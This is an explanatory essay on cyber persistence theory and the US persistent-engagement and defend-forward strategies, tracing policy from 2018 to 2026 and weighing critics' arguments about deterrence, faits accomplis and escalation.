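# Cyber persistence theory, the US defend-forward strategy, and what AI changes

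## How the United States moved from cyber deterrence to persistent engagement

Cyber persistence theory is an account of how states gain and lose security in cyberspace. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett set it out in a 2022 book of the same name. They argue that a state becomes secure by continuously holding the initiative in exploiting rivals' vulnerabilities and closing its own, and that threats to punish intruders do little. US Cyber Command has followed much the same reasoning since 2018 under the name persistent engagement. That year the Pentagon also adopted a companion policy, defend forward, which calls for disrupting malicious cyber activity at or near its source, outside US military networks.

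Both ideas grew out of disappointment with deterrence, which had been the basis of American thinking about major threats since the early nuclear age.

### Deterrence and its limits in cyberspace

To deter an opponent is to persuade it that an act is not worthwhile. A state can threaten to punish the act afterwards, or it can build defences good enough that an attempt would probably fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Deterrence is a form of coercion, the use of threats to influence another party's choices. Another form is what the economist Thomas Schelling called compellence, using threats to make an opponent start doing something or stop what it is already doing. Compellence is usually harder because the opponent has to back down visibly. Much of what Washington faced by 2016 was a problem of compellence, since foreign intelligence services had been inside American networks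 for years and a threat would have to make them stop.

The threat of punishment must also be believable. The opponent must know which acts would trigger it, expect the victim to work out who was responsible, and think the victim would go through with it. Secret intrusions make all three conditions harder to meet, and the law gives little help. The UN Charter forbids the use of force between states and lets a state defend itself against an "armed attack". Lawyers mostly judge a cyber operation by its effects, so code that wrecked a power station might qualify as an armed attack, while copying files almost certainly would not. Officials describe the milder activity as falling below the threshold of armed conflict, though no treaty defines that threshold precisely. Few people would believe a president who threatened to answer espionage with missiles.

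Officials concluded that events confirmed this. In 2015 the government disclosed that intruders had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from the federal personnel agency, a theft that officials linked to China. In 2016 Russian military intelligence officers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails, while staff of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. The Obama administration responded to the election interference by imposing sanctions and expelling 35 Russian officials. In March 2018 General Paul Nakasone, then the nominee to lead Cyber Command, told senators that adversaries did not expect much to happen to them.

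In the public summary of its Cyber Strategy, the Department of Defense (2018) said that competitors "deterred from engaging the United States and our allies in an armed conflict" were using cyberspace to steal technology, disrupt government and commerce, and challenge democratic processes. On this reading, deterrence still prevented war, but rivals had shifted their efforts to actions short of it.

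The record of coercion was more mixed than this suggests. *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (Healey and Snyder, 2026) points to Chinese theft of commercial secrets. In 2013 Tom Donilon, President Obama's national security adviser, publicly told Beijing that such theft put the whole relationship at risk. China later cut these operations drastically, according to senior US cyber officials and the security company FireEye. Healey and Snyder count this among the steepest drops in adversary activity, and diplomats achieved it without a military operation. Still, by 2018 the Pentagon was accusing China of "persistently exfiltrating sensitive information" from American institutions. Either the drop did not last, or it never extended to other kinds of spying. The case against threats was therefore stronger for political espionage and election interference than for cyber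 activity as a whole.

### The authors and the command

People who built the theory also helped write the policy. From 2014 to 2018 Goldman directed the staff group that wrote Cyber Command's 2018 vision. The group served the officer who heads both the command and the National Security Agency. Goldman then advised the State Department's policy planning office on cyber matters in 2018 and 2019, and later returned to Cyber Command as a strategist. Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, was scholar-in-residence at the command and the agency in 2016. Fischerkeller is a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit centre that works for the Pentagon.

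The book that followed was openly aimed at policymakers. Stafford Ward, a Cyber Command planner who reviewed it for a military journal (Ward (2023), in *Cyber Persistence Theory*), counted it among the few recent books written to shape how they think. The book's three authors wrote in The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* that by 2018 the United States had begun to align its operations with the logic they describe. That is weak evidence for the theory, given who did the aligning. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2026), in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*, observe that the theory now "permeates" numerous countries' national cyber strategies. This too shows that the theory is influential but leaves open whether it works.

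### What changed in 2018

Cyber Command, created in 2009, built a force of 133 teams and became a full combatant command in its first decade, as Jacquelyn Schneider, Goldman and Michael Warner record in *Ten Years In* (2020). For most of that time it worked under tight rules. A 2012 presidential directive required a long interdepartmental review, often reaching the president, for operations with serious consequences. Deterrence was a central part of the Pentagon's 2015 strategy, under which the military would preferably act only after network defence and law enforcement options had been exhausted.

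U.S. Cyber Command first broke with deterrence in March 2018, when it published a new vision. Writing in Lawfare that month, Harknett called it in effect a new command strategy, based on the recognition that cyberspace had changed fundamentally since 2009. *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority* argued that the United States could "influence and shape adversary behavior" through persistent operations. A commander who accepted this would keep forces in constant contact with the adversary instead of waiting to respond to an attack. The vision also stated that superiority on land, at sea, in the air and in space "in no small part depends on superiority in cyberspace". The word "superiority" mattered later because the vision left open whether the aim was to keep a rivalry within bounds or to win it.

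The Defense Department's Cyber Strategy followed in September and committed the whole department to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including "activity that falls ...". It also gave the military a role in protecting the homeland by acting abroad against threats to critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, whether or not an attack would impair the armed forces. During day-to-day competition, US forces would also collect intelligence and prepare capabilities for use in a crisis.

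The 2018 strategy kept deterrence. The department gave priority to deterring cyber activities "that constitute a use of force", and backed the threat with the full range of military responses. But the same passage also called for using all instruments of national power to deter malicious activity that "would threaten U.S. national interests", a description wide enough to cover most serious espionage. The strategy therefore did not cleanly separate deterrence above the use-of-force threshold from continuous contest below it. The department also endorsed voluntary norms drawn up by a UN group of experts, including a bar on damaging civilian critical infrastructure in peacetime. The strategy was a compromise among several ways of thinking, and later officials could quote the parts that supported their own views.

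In August 2018 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which replaced the 2012 directive. Its text is classified, so the public knows it only through officials' descriptions. Fifth Domain's *Department of Defense unveils new cyber strategy* (2018) lists new authorities that moved some of the president's responsibilities for cyber operations abroad to the Pentagon among that year's changes. In practice, the defense secretary could approve many operations without the old review, which made a continuous campaign administratively possible.

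Congress provided the remaining legal authority in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019, also signed that August. American law requires a written presidential finding for covert action (secret activity abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge) but exempts "traditional military activities". Lawyers had disagreed about whether the exemption covered secret cyber operations far from any battlefield. Section 1632 settled the question by classing clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. Section 1642 authorised proportionate action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat and deter active campaigns of attack by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, including attempts to influence elections. Officials still treat the 2018 authorities as the turning point. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, traced the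 department's present posture to them in a speech covered by Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*.

### Persistent engagement, defend forward and hunt forward

Officials and journalists often use "persistent engagement" and "defend forward" interchangeably. Persistent engagement is Cyber Command's practice of contesting adversaries continuously, whether or not they have just attacked. Defend forward refers to where it does this, which is as close as possible to the origin of the threat. The Pentagon's 2018 fact sheet, as Lawfare quoted it that September, defined the phrase as "confronting threats before they reach U.S. networks". Mark Esper, then defense secretary, made a similar point a year later in a speech that the Department of Defense reported: "We need to do more than just play goal line defense."

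In a hunt forward mission, a foreign government invites a Cyber Command team onto its networks to look for intruders who may also be targeting the United States. The team's findings help the host clean up its networks and give American defenders early warning of the intruders' tools. Unlike operations inside an adversary's systems, these missions have the host's consent.

The new approach had its first well-known trial during the 2018 midterm elections. On polling day, Cyber Command cut the Internet Research Agency's access to the internet, as the Washington Post reported the following February. This was persistent engagement because the command briefly took away the company's means of running a disinformation campaign, rather than recommending sanctions after one had reached American voters. It was also defend forward because the command acted against the company's own connection in St Petersburg.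 Hunt-forward teams had meanwhile gone to Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine to study Russian methods.

The operation's effect is harder to judge. The company lost its connection when a last burst of false stories could have done the most harm, but there is no public evidence of what its staff would have posted, and an outage of a day or so destroys nothing. Even this showcase operation does not fit the theory neatly, because Cyber Command combined disruption with a traditional deterrent threat. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that the command had been sending messages to individual Russian operatives to deter them, telling them that Americans knew who they were and were tracking their work.

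### From defend forward to dominance

The Biden administration continued the approach it had inherited. In its *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary*, the Department of Defense reported that it had conducted "a significant number of cyberspace operations" by defending forward since 2018, and said it was building on that strategy.

In March 2026 the White House issued President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America. It is seven pages long, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). The national strategies of 2018 and 2023 ran to 40 and 39 pages, according to Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026). Analysts noted in CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* that much of the implementation plan is classified, so the public text is clearer about the administration's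 aims than its methods.

Some of that intent follows the reasoning of 2018. The administration wants to find and defeat hostile hackers "before they breach our networks and systems" (quoted in Johnson, *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries*), which is close to the wording of the old fact sheet. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also found that the emphasis on disrupting attackers had appeared in Biden's 2023 national strategy, but that the confrontational tone was new. Other passages rely on deterrence. The White House wrote, "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm" (quoted by GovConWire). Threatening to respond to an attack outside cyberspace as well as within it is ordinary deterrence by punishment. The administration also hopes that AI-powered defences will "deter intrusions at scale". This is deterrence by denial, aimed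 at the everyday intrusions that persistence theorists think deterrence cannot prevent.

Sutton's testimony to Congress in April 2026 mixed the same elements. Sutton told a House subcommittee of a duty to equip the force "to dominate across the spectrum of conflict", as The Record reported. A week later, Sutton promised the Senate a force that would give the president options "to deter conflict, achieve strategic advantage, defend our critical networks" and defeat aggression if necessary, according to AFCEA's *The Pentagon Is Working on Its Cyber Strategy and Action Plan*. Deterring *conflict* is compatible with the theory, whose objection to deterrence applies only below that level, but dominance fits less well. Healey and Snyder quote Sutton as saying that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain" from a position of strength that deters adversaries, and they contrast this aim with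 the theory's leaning towards a rivalry that states manage and nobody wins outright. They are right about the contrast, but the aim of dominance predates 2026. As they point out, the White House already lamented in its 2018 strategy that Americans had taken their supremacy in cyberspace for granted.

The boldest change is in who may act. The March strategy included language about unleashing companies to disrupt adversary networks, and readers disagreed about what this meant. Davis Wright Tremaine thought it might refer only to familiar joint work, in which technology firms help the Justice Department take down criminals' infrastructure. The CSIS analysts saw something close to "hack back", private retaliation against intruders, which was illegal at the time. In August 2026 the White House authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets. *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital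 mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026) likens this to privateering, the old practice of licensing private ships to raid an enemy's trade, but the permission is narrower than the comparison suggests. It covers vetted companies, government-approved operations and foreign cybercriminal groups, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). Using private firms adds capacity for disruption at the source, which fits the 2018 reasoning. It also adds operators who might interfere with one another, and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense have yet to settle their respective responsibilities.

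The Pentagon was expected to publish a new cyber strategy in September, its first since 2023, which should show how these strands fit together. Early that month, three people familiar with the plan told Defense One to expect it the following week. Otto's report on Sutton's speech of 22 September mentioned no published strategy, and there is no clear sign that the department has released one since. For now, officials' previews are the best guide to its contents. Sutton had named three priorities: building cyber capabilities into every domain of warfare, gaining an advantage over adversaries, and reorganising the cyber forces. Defense One expected the strategy to emphasise giving regional commanders cyber options that they can plan alongside airstrikes.

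Sutton took a similar view in the September speech, saying that cyber was no longer just a "cyber-on-cyber tool" for countering other hackers and that leaders could use it below the level of armed conflict "before having to move forward to our kinetic options". This treats cyber operations as an early step in an escalation that leads to physical force. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett instead think states can win or lose lasting advantage below the threshold of armed conflict, without needing to escalate. The difference matters in practice because the same teams must serve both purposes, and Sutton admitted that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have". Months earlier, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran and the Threats* had called it "far from certain" that Cyber Command could support a war and still step up its separate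 campaigns of disruption.

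## The theory's argument, premise by premise

Cyber persistence theory is an argument from structure. Its authors start from facts about networked computing and try to derive how any state must behave in that setting, whatever its government or aims. Fischerkeller and Harknett laid out most of the reasoning in an essay for *Policy Roundtable*, a 2020 collection by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, and Harknett's lectures supply the point about attrition. In order, the steps are:

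1. Computer networks are interconnected, so connected states are in constant contact with one another.
2. Those networks always contain exploitable vulnerabilities, and the vulnerabilities keep changing.
3. A defender can stop a particular intrusion but cannot wear the attacker down by doing so.
4. Security therefore requires initiative persistence: a state must keep acting first, closing its own vulnerabilities and exploiting those of others.
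5. Since exploitation pays directly, states will mostly take what they want and seldom bother with threats.

It is possible to accept the description in steps 1 to 3 and still doubt the advice in step 4.

### Nuclear, conventional and cyber security

Cyber persistence theory distinguishes three "strategic environments", and states achieve security differently in each. In the nuclear environment, Fischerkeller says in *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, security "rests in the mind of your adversary". No defence can reliably stop a nuclear attack, so a state has to persuade its opponent not to launch one. Harknett adds in *How Strategy Must Align to Strategic Environments* that the size of the destruction matters less than its certainty. Leaders can foresee the outcome and know they could not limit the damage.

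Commanders of conventional forces have no such foresight. At Verdun in 1916, a general could always hope that the next day's attack would go better. Conventional security depends on whether conditions favour attack or defence, and on choosing a strategy to match. Trench warfare favoured the defender, and attrition eventually ended the offensives.

According to cyber persistence theory, cyberspace has neither the certainty that makes nuclear threats work nor the attrition that rewards a good conventional defence, so security there depends on initiative. In The National Interest, the theory's proponents argue that nuclear security comes from holding back while threatening an assured response, conventional security from occasional action in crises and wars, and cyber security from acting all the time.

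The scheme simplifies history, since conventional armies also deter. But the theory allows that the three environments coexist, and its argument requires only that cyberspace has its own logic.

### Constant contact on shifting ground

Constant contact means that connected networks can always reach each other, whereas an army has to cross a border to reach its enemy. Fischerkeller and Harknett add that a state can escape this by cutting itself off from the global network. The Lowy Institute's *Binary error*, a review of the book, notes that disconnecting would forfeit the benefits of cyberspace and weaken a country's security overall. The premise is sound for any state that wants a modern economy, although such a state can still isolate its most sensitive systems.

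Healey and Snyder describe constant contact as cyber forces "continuously contesting for initiative and advantage". This is a stronger claim than that a state's rivals can always reach it, since a state within reach is not necessarily under attack all the time. The step from constant reach to constant contest depends on the premise about vulnerabilities.

*Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2021) defines vulnerability broadly, to include weaknesses in procedures, data and users as well as in software. An employee who can be tricked into giving up a password counts, so every large organisation is almost certainly vulnerable somewhere. These weaknesses also keep changing. In *Cyber Persistence* (2017), Harknett points out that every new version of a program, piece of hardware or working process changes the terrain, and that companies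 and individuals make most of these changes for reasons unrelated to national security. A routine update can shut an intruder out overnight, and may also open a different way in. Yet the network as a whole keeps running, so states can exploit it on a large scale without much fear of breaking it.

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who spent a year as scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks none of this calls for a new theory. *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (Rovner 2019) lists five things that rival states do in cyberspace. They race to collect information, race to use it to their advantage, covertly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances, sabotage each other's capabilities, and put assets in place to gather intelligence in a future conflict. Spy services did all five before the internet existed. Jon Lindsay, another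 contributor to the roundtable, defines intelligence as "secret statecraft" and argues that success depends more on an organisation's skill at deception than on any special feature of the internet. Lindsay also sees a bureaucratic motive for describing cyber operations as something other than spying, because a young military command can then claim more money and authority.

The choice of label has practical consequences. Chesney and Smeets observe that if cyber conflict is an intelligence contest, victory is not achievable. New international norms also become less necessary, since spies have long had their own unwritten rules.

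Fischerkeller and Harknett reply that deception matters but that the intelligence contest is part of a larger competition. Their main evidence is scale. Michael Warner, a historian at Cyber Command, supports them in the same collection, arguing that secrecy used to keep covert action small, whereas the Internet Research Agency reached millions of Americans, some of whom passed its messages on. Lindsay answers that scale makes intelligence more important without turning it into something else.

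North Korea is the theory's best example. A UN panel estimated in 2019 that the country had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes by stealing from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Fischerkeller and Harknett estimate that this was more than three times what it had earned from four decades of counterfeiting. The thefts took money rather than information, and the regime used the money to defeat sanctions, so the campaign fits badly into Rovner's list. Most espionage does fit the list, and Rovner's account therefore covers the bulk of individual operations. The case for a separate theory depends on whether campaigns like North Korea's are common and large enough to shift power between states.

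### Defence that does not add up

Harknett describes cyberspace as a place where "you can defend, but you defend only in the moment". Blocking an intrusion leaves the intruder's capacity almost untouched. Unlike an army that loses soldiers in a failed assault on a trench, a hacker who fails to enter a network usually loses only some time and perhaps a tool, and can try somewhere else the next day.

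In 2017 Harknett called such an environment "offense-persistent". By 2023 a nearly identical sentence used "initiative-persistent" instead. The new term is better because a defender can also hold the initiative, by finding and closing a vulnerability before anyone uses it.

If successful defence cannot exhaust attackers, it is unclear why Cyber Command's raids on their servers should. In the roundtable, Rovner notes that the command expects the burden on adversaries to accumulate until they recognise it, and that nobody has a formula for when irritation becomes intolerable. The theorists write in The National Interest that the goal is instead to "preclude strategic consequences, not shape mindsets", so a campaign can succeed even if the adversary keeps trying, as long as it gains nothing that matters.

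Harknett's own slides are less strict, describing defend forward as undermining an aggressor's "confidence" and as a way to "persistently degrade the effectiveness of adversary capabilities". Undermining confidence is a way of shaping a mindset, and persistent degradation is hard to distinguish from attrition.

Healey and Snyder object to the inference itself. They argue that if the problem is that cyberspace lacks defensible borders, building fortifications is a more natural response than striking back. One possible reply is that initiative persistence already includes fortification. Fischerkeller (2020), in *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace*, gives an example that didn't require entering a foreign network: the NSA told Microsoft about a critical flaw in Windows 10, and Microsoft patched it in January 2020 before it became widely known. But if fortification counts,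 the premise supports acting early and leaves open how much of that action should be offensive.

### Initiative persistence and what deterrence still explains

Fischerkeller and Harknett define initiative persistence as a "continuous orientation toward anticipating the exploitation of vulnerability before it occurs", combined with an understanding of how to exploit others' vulnerabilities. They apply the concept to civilian agencies and companies as well as the military. They argue that restraint brings losses in cyberspace and initiative brings gains, the reverse of the nuclear case.

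The theory's proponents give two reasons why deterrence fails below the level of armed conflict. First, a government that announces exactly what it will punish tells its rivals how much they can do safely, while a government that stays vague looks as if it wants a way out. Kenneth Rapuano, then an assistant secretary of defense, described this dilemma to senators in 2017. Second, sanctions weaken as the target learns to evade them, while the gains from continuous hacking grow, so the punishment never outweighs the gains. Fischerkeller and Harknett cite a study of nearly 200 cases in which American economic sanctions achieved their goals only 30% of the time. Sanctions did work in some of those cases, however, and the fall in Chinese commercial theft after 2013 suggests that pressure sometimes works in cyberspace too.

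The theory must also account for what deterrence has achieved. No state has used cyber means to harm the United States on the scale of an armed attack. Rovner considers deterrence "mostly irrelevant" to everyday spying but makes an exception for major operations against critical infrastructure. These operations take a lot of time, money and organisation, and they would provoke such a fierce response that the threat of retaliation is believable.

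The authors have come to accept much of this. Harknett's central thesis in 2017 was that "cyberspace precludes deterrence". Four years later Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote that operations equivalent to an armed attack "appear to be dissuaded through cross-domain deterrence", meaning threats to respond outside cyberspace. All three authors wrote more cautiously in Joint Force Quarterly's *Letter to the Editor* (2023) that deterrence "may succeed" against such attacks but plainly does not provide security below that level.

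The concession is sensible, but it weakens the argument from structure. Power stations are vulnerable and connected to networks, just as personnel databases are. If threats help to explain why states steal from the databases but don't wreck the power stations, then interconnection and vulnerability alone cannot explain state behaviour. The theory includes a further explanation, a tacit understanding called agreed competition, which raises its own questions.

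### Exploitation and the cyber fait accompli

Harknett defines exploitation as "using code to take advantage of others' cyber vulnerabilities" to gain strategic advantage. Ward quotes the book as dividing exploitation into a primary form, the cyber fait accompli, and a secondary form, direct cyber engagement, in which two sides contend for control. Harknett expects direct engagement to stay rare while so many easier openings exist.

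Cyber persistence theory takes its idea of the fait accompli from the study of territorial disputes, above all from the political scientist Dan Altman. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Is Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence in the 21st Century?* (2018), Altman said that challengers get what they want by brute force, coercion or fait accompli, and that the fait accompli is far more common than the other two. The U.S. Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* cites Altman's count of 65 cases since 1945 in which states used limited force to seize limited territory. The classic example is Crimea, where Russia took about 10,000 square miles and two million people from Ukraine in 2014, with one Ukrainian casualty.

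Fischerkeller adapted the idea in June 2020, defining a cyber fait accompli as a "limited unilateral gain at a target's expense" that the attacker keeps when the target "chooses to relent rather than escalate in retaliation". The 2022 book keeps the opening words but changes the condition. Dale Peterson's *All Sides Accept Some Level Of Compromise Of Critical Infrastructure* quotes the new text, in which the attacker keeps the gain if the victim is "unaware of the loss", or aware of it but "unable or unwilling to respond". Fischerkeller and Harknett had already used this wording in the roundtable, three months after the first version.

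The revision fixed a problem, because a target can choose to relent only if it knows what has happened, and many victims of hacking do not. But the new definition is so wide that it covers almost any successful intrusion. Nearly every outcome counts as a fait accompli, except when a target that is aware, able and willing to respond recovers what it lost. The claim that faits accomplis are the dominant behaviour in cyberspace then means little more than that most successful hackers keep what they take.

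The book also describes the immediate gain as "the setting of security conditions in one's favor", a rearrangement of cyberspace itself. In 2020 Fischerkeller stressed that most attackers wanted something beyond cyberspace, such as money to fund missiles. The two statements are compatible if access to the network is the immediate gain and the money comes later.

A fait accompli differs from coercion because the attacker takes something without needing the victim to respond, and may do best if the victim never notices. Coercion can fail because the victim misreads the demand or doubts the threat. According to Fischerkeller, a fait accompli fails in execution only because the defender anticipated it.

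The differences from a land grab are just as important. Altman's challengers take what is left exposed by imprecise or incomplete red lines, the points at which a defender has said it will respond, whereas Fischerkeller's attackers look for weaknesses in the technology. A land grab usually yields one small piece of territory, but a state can run many intrusions as a single campaign and add up the results. The attacker also doesn't have to be quick. The security company Mandiant reported in 2013 that Chinese hackers stealing intellectual property had stayed inside their targets' networks for an average of 356 days.

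These differences lead to opposite advice. Altman recommends red lines that are precise, complete and verifiable. Fischerkeller thinks better red lines would do little, because the opportunity does not come from any flaw in them.

### Two worked cases

Fischerkeller's main example of a cyber fait accompli is the theft of the federal personnel agency's background-check records. The intruders found a way into the agency's systems and copied the files. They made no demand, and their success did not depend on any American decision. When US officials discovered the theft, they did not escalate, and China kept the data.

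Under the 2020 definition, the fait accompli was complete only at that last stage, when the United States knew of the loss and relented. Under the book's definition, it was complete as soon as the files were out, because the agency was unaware of the loss. The case also shows why the definition needs the word "unable", since Ukraine could in principle retake Crimea, but no retaliation can make a foreign intelligence service forget what it has read. Rovner could describe the whole episode as ordinary espionage on a large scale, and Fischerkeller's account does not rule that out.

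The second case is a flaw in Windows known as EternalBlue, after the tool the NSA built to exploit it. The tool became public in April 2017, and within seven months hackers had used the flaw in four different ways. WannaCry locked users' files and demanded payment. NotPetya looked like ransomware but simply destroyed data. Retefe redirected traffic between banks and their customers, and WannaMine used its victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency.

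Fischerkeller asks what red line could have covered all this. A government could have announced one after each attack, when the damage was already done, or tried to guess in advance everything attackers might use the flaw for. Closing the flaw doesn't require predicting those uses.

The argument works against red lines that name particular kinds of misuse, but it is weaker against red lines based on effects. A government can threaten to retaliate for a given level of damage, whatever flaw the attacker used and whatever the purpose. Deterrence of the gravest attacks already works roughly this way. Retefe and WannaMine were criminal schemes of a kind that threats between governments were never likely to prevent.

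EternalBlue also shows that the two aims of initiative persistence, exploiting others' vulnerabilities and removing one's own, can conflict. The NSA had kept the flaw for its own use, but American hospitals and companies ran the same software as everyone else, so leaving the flaw open abroad left it open at home. Finding the flaw early was not enough to remove it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, before any of the four attacks, but the attacks still succeeded against machines whose owners had not installed it.

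### Whether small gains add up

The theory matters for national power only if exploitation accumulates into something large. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that it usually does not. A cyber operation can be fast, intense in its effects or well controlled, but gaining more of one tends to mean losing some of the other two. Hackers who rush have less time to study a system, so they achieve less or lose control of the result. NotPetya caused enormous damage and spread far beyond Ukraine, where it started. In a case study of the Russia-Ukraine conflict, Maschmeyer found that these constraints limited the usefulness of cyber operations. *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (2021), also by Maschmeyer, applies this finding to persistent engagement and argues that the fears behind it overestimate the threat's extent and novelty.

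Jason Healey, a critic of persistent engagement, objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that this assessment ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

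Fischerkeller and Harknett had already answered a similar argument in the roundtable. Lindsay and others hold that deception does not scale because valuable targets are harder to fool and each new target needs its own deception. Fischerkeller and Harknett respond that a campaign can go after many poorly protected targets at once, and point to the hundreds or even thousands of companies from which Chinese hackers sought intellectual property. The combined loss may be significant even though each theft is minor.

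This is a good answer for slow theft. An intruder who spends a year copying files gives up speed and intensity but keeps control, which Maschmeyer's trade-off allows. The answer does not help a state that needs a dramatic effect on a particular day. Even with slow theft, the gains accumulate unevenly. Stolen money can be spent at once, which is why North Korea is such a strong example. Stolen designs are less useful because, as Rovner points out, stealing intellectual property does not guarantee being able to reverse-engineer it. Fischerkeller cites estimates that Chinese theft costs the American economy between $250 billion and $600 billion a year. That wide range shows how uncertain the total is, and China does not necessarily gain as much as American firms lose.

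### Could the theory be wrong?

Healey and Snyder suspect that the theory is appealing because it has described recent cyber conflict well. They complain that its only remedy for continued attacks is to "defend forward harder". Healey has been asking since 2018 for criteria that would show the approach was failing.

The book's fourth chapter tries to test the theory by deriving hypotheses, among them that states will operate persistently and seldom escalate, and comparing them with the public record. These are real predictions, but the record was largely known when the book was written, and other theories predict much the same. Rovner, for example, also expects constant activity short of war. Even a fall in attacks would not settle the matter, because the book allows that persistent campaigns may produce a "deterrent effect" without being a strategy of deterrence.

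Their claims about strategy are harder still to check. In The National Interest they say that a state which follows the logic of its environment may still fail, because its opponents "might simply be better at competing". American losses since 2018 therefore do not count against the theory, even though American successes count in its favour. But the same passage also forecasts that states that do not adapt "will most certainly lose", which could turn out to be false. A well-connected country that patched its systems, left its rivals' networks alone and lost no ground over a decade or two would disprove it.

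## Does competition in cyberspace stay below armed conflict?

Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett think the United States can act first inside rivals' networks, every day, without starting a war. Their view rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that cyber operations have rarely led to armed force. The second is that this is because states tacitly agree to keep their competition below that level. The third is a prediction that more American activity will make the limits clearer and cyberspace more stable. Healey and Snyder roughly accept the first claim but doubt the other two.

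### Agreed competition and tacit bargaining

Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, observed that the two sides in a limited war often hold back in ways they have never negotiated. He called this an "agreed battle", though the agreement could be unspoken, lopsided and poorly understood by both sides. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) applied the idea to peacetime hacking and called the result "agreed competition". It ranges from inactivity to operations whose effects fall just short of those of an armed attack.

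Kahn listed three ways to escalate a limited war: fight harder, widen the area, or draw in allies. Fischerkeller and Harknett treat the last two as ordinary moves in cyberspace, not as escalation. A state that breaks into more systems is widening, and one that routes an operation through other people's computers is compounding. The danger is intensification, meaning effects that become more frequent, longer, more damaging or more visible. Physical damage breaks the agreement. By that standard Stuxnet, the code that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, broke it, although no spiral followed and the states involved went back to routine intrusions. A War on the Rocks review of the 2022 book instead lists the destruction of the centrifuges among examples of the cheaper, safer competition that the theory describes. If careful readers of the theory disagree about whether Stuxnet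 crossed the line, governments may too.

Fischerkeller and Harknett give several reasons why states would keep cyber competition below armed conflict. A cyber war would probably be long and expensive and bring few lasting gains. A state that can gain power without a war also has little reason to start one. And crossing the threshold would let the victim claim self-defence and reply with conventional weapons. The fear of such a reply is the cross-domain deterrence that Fischerkeller and Harknett later acknowledged.

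It is also hard to tell a tacit agreement from a coincidence. Governments that decide separately that war isn't worth it behave the same way as governments that have tacitly agreed to avoid it. Kahn's definition is loose enough to cover both cases, but an agreement is likely to last longer. It gives each side some reason to hold back because the other does, whereas restraint that each side chose separately ends as soon as one side's calculation changes.

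The prediction draws on Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies who don't trust each other can still settle on limits by watching what the other does. Fischerkeller (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, adapts two terms to describe this process: a focal point is a feature on which both sides' attention converges, and a boundary condition is the range of conduct they come to accept around it. The main focal point is the threshold of armed conflict. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, concede that understandings about conduct below that threshold are still forming. The United States declined to fight over Chinese theft and Russian election interference, but that does not mean it accepted them.

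More contact should therefore bring more clarity, which they admit may seem counter-intuitive. On this reasoning, Moscow should have learned something about American tolerance for election interference when Cyber Command cut off the Internet Research Agency in 2018. Jim Miller and Neal Pollard, writing in Lawfare in 2019, welcomed the emphasis on learning but rejected the idea of an agreed competition confined to cyberspace. Their objection was reasonable, since a government that is losing online can respond with tariffs or troops.

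The 2018 paper also argues that agreed competition should break down only if one side keeps losing until its relative power declines, and it turns to force to reverse that decline. Persistent engagement is supposed to prevent this by keeping the United States from becoming the losing side. But by the same logic, winning too much could drive an adversary to use force, so Fischerkeller and Harknett advise restraint for a state that gains a sustained advantage.

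### Experiments, wargames and cases

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness found no correlation between cyber operations among rival states and later escalation to crisis or war. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) survey the field in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* and report that observational studies, surveys and simulations all find little link between cyber attacks and escalation. Researchers have since tried to explain this pattern.

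Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans to imagine an attack on a US power plant and measured their support for retaliatory air strikes. The design that Schneider (2018) presented had nine scenarios, which combined three means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). Respondents were considerably more reluctant to escalate after a cyber attack than after a conventional or nuclear one. The design separates the means of attack from its effects, which is seldom possible with real attacks. The finding is hard to square with agreed competition, whose ceiling depends on effects alone. If people tolerate more harm when it comes through a computer, the real ceiling may be higher than the theory implies. However, the respondents were members of the public reacting to a hypothetical attack, and a president facing a real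 blackout might react differently.

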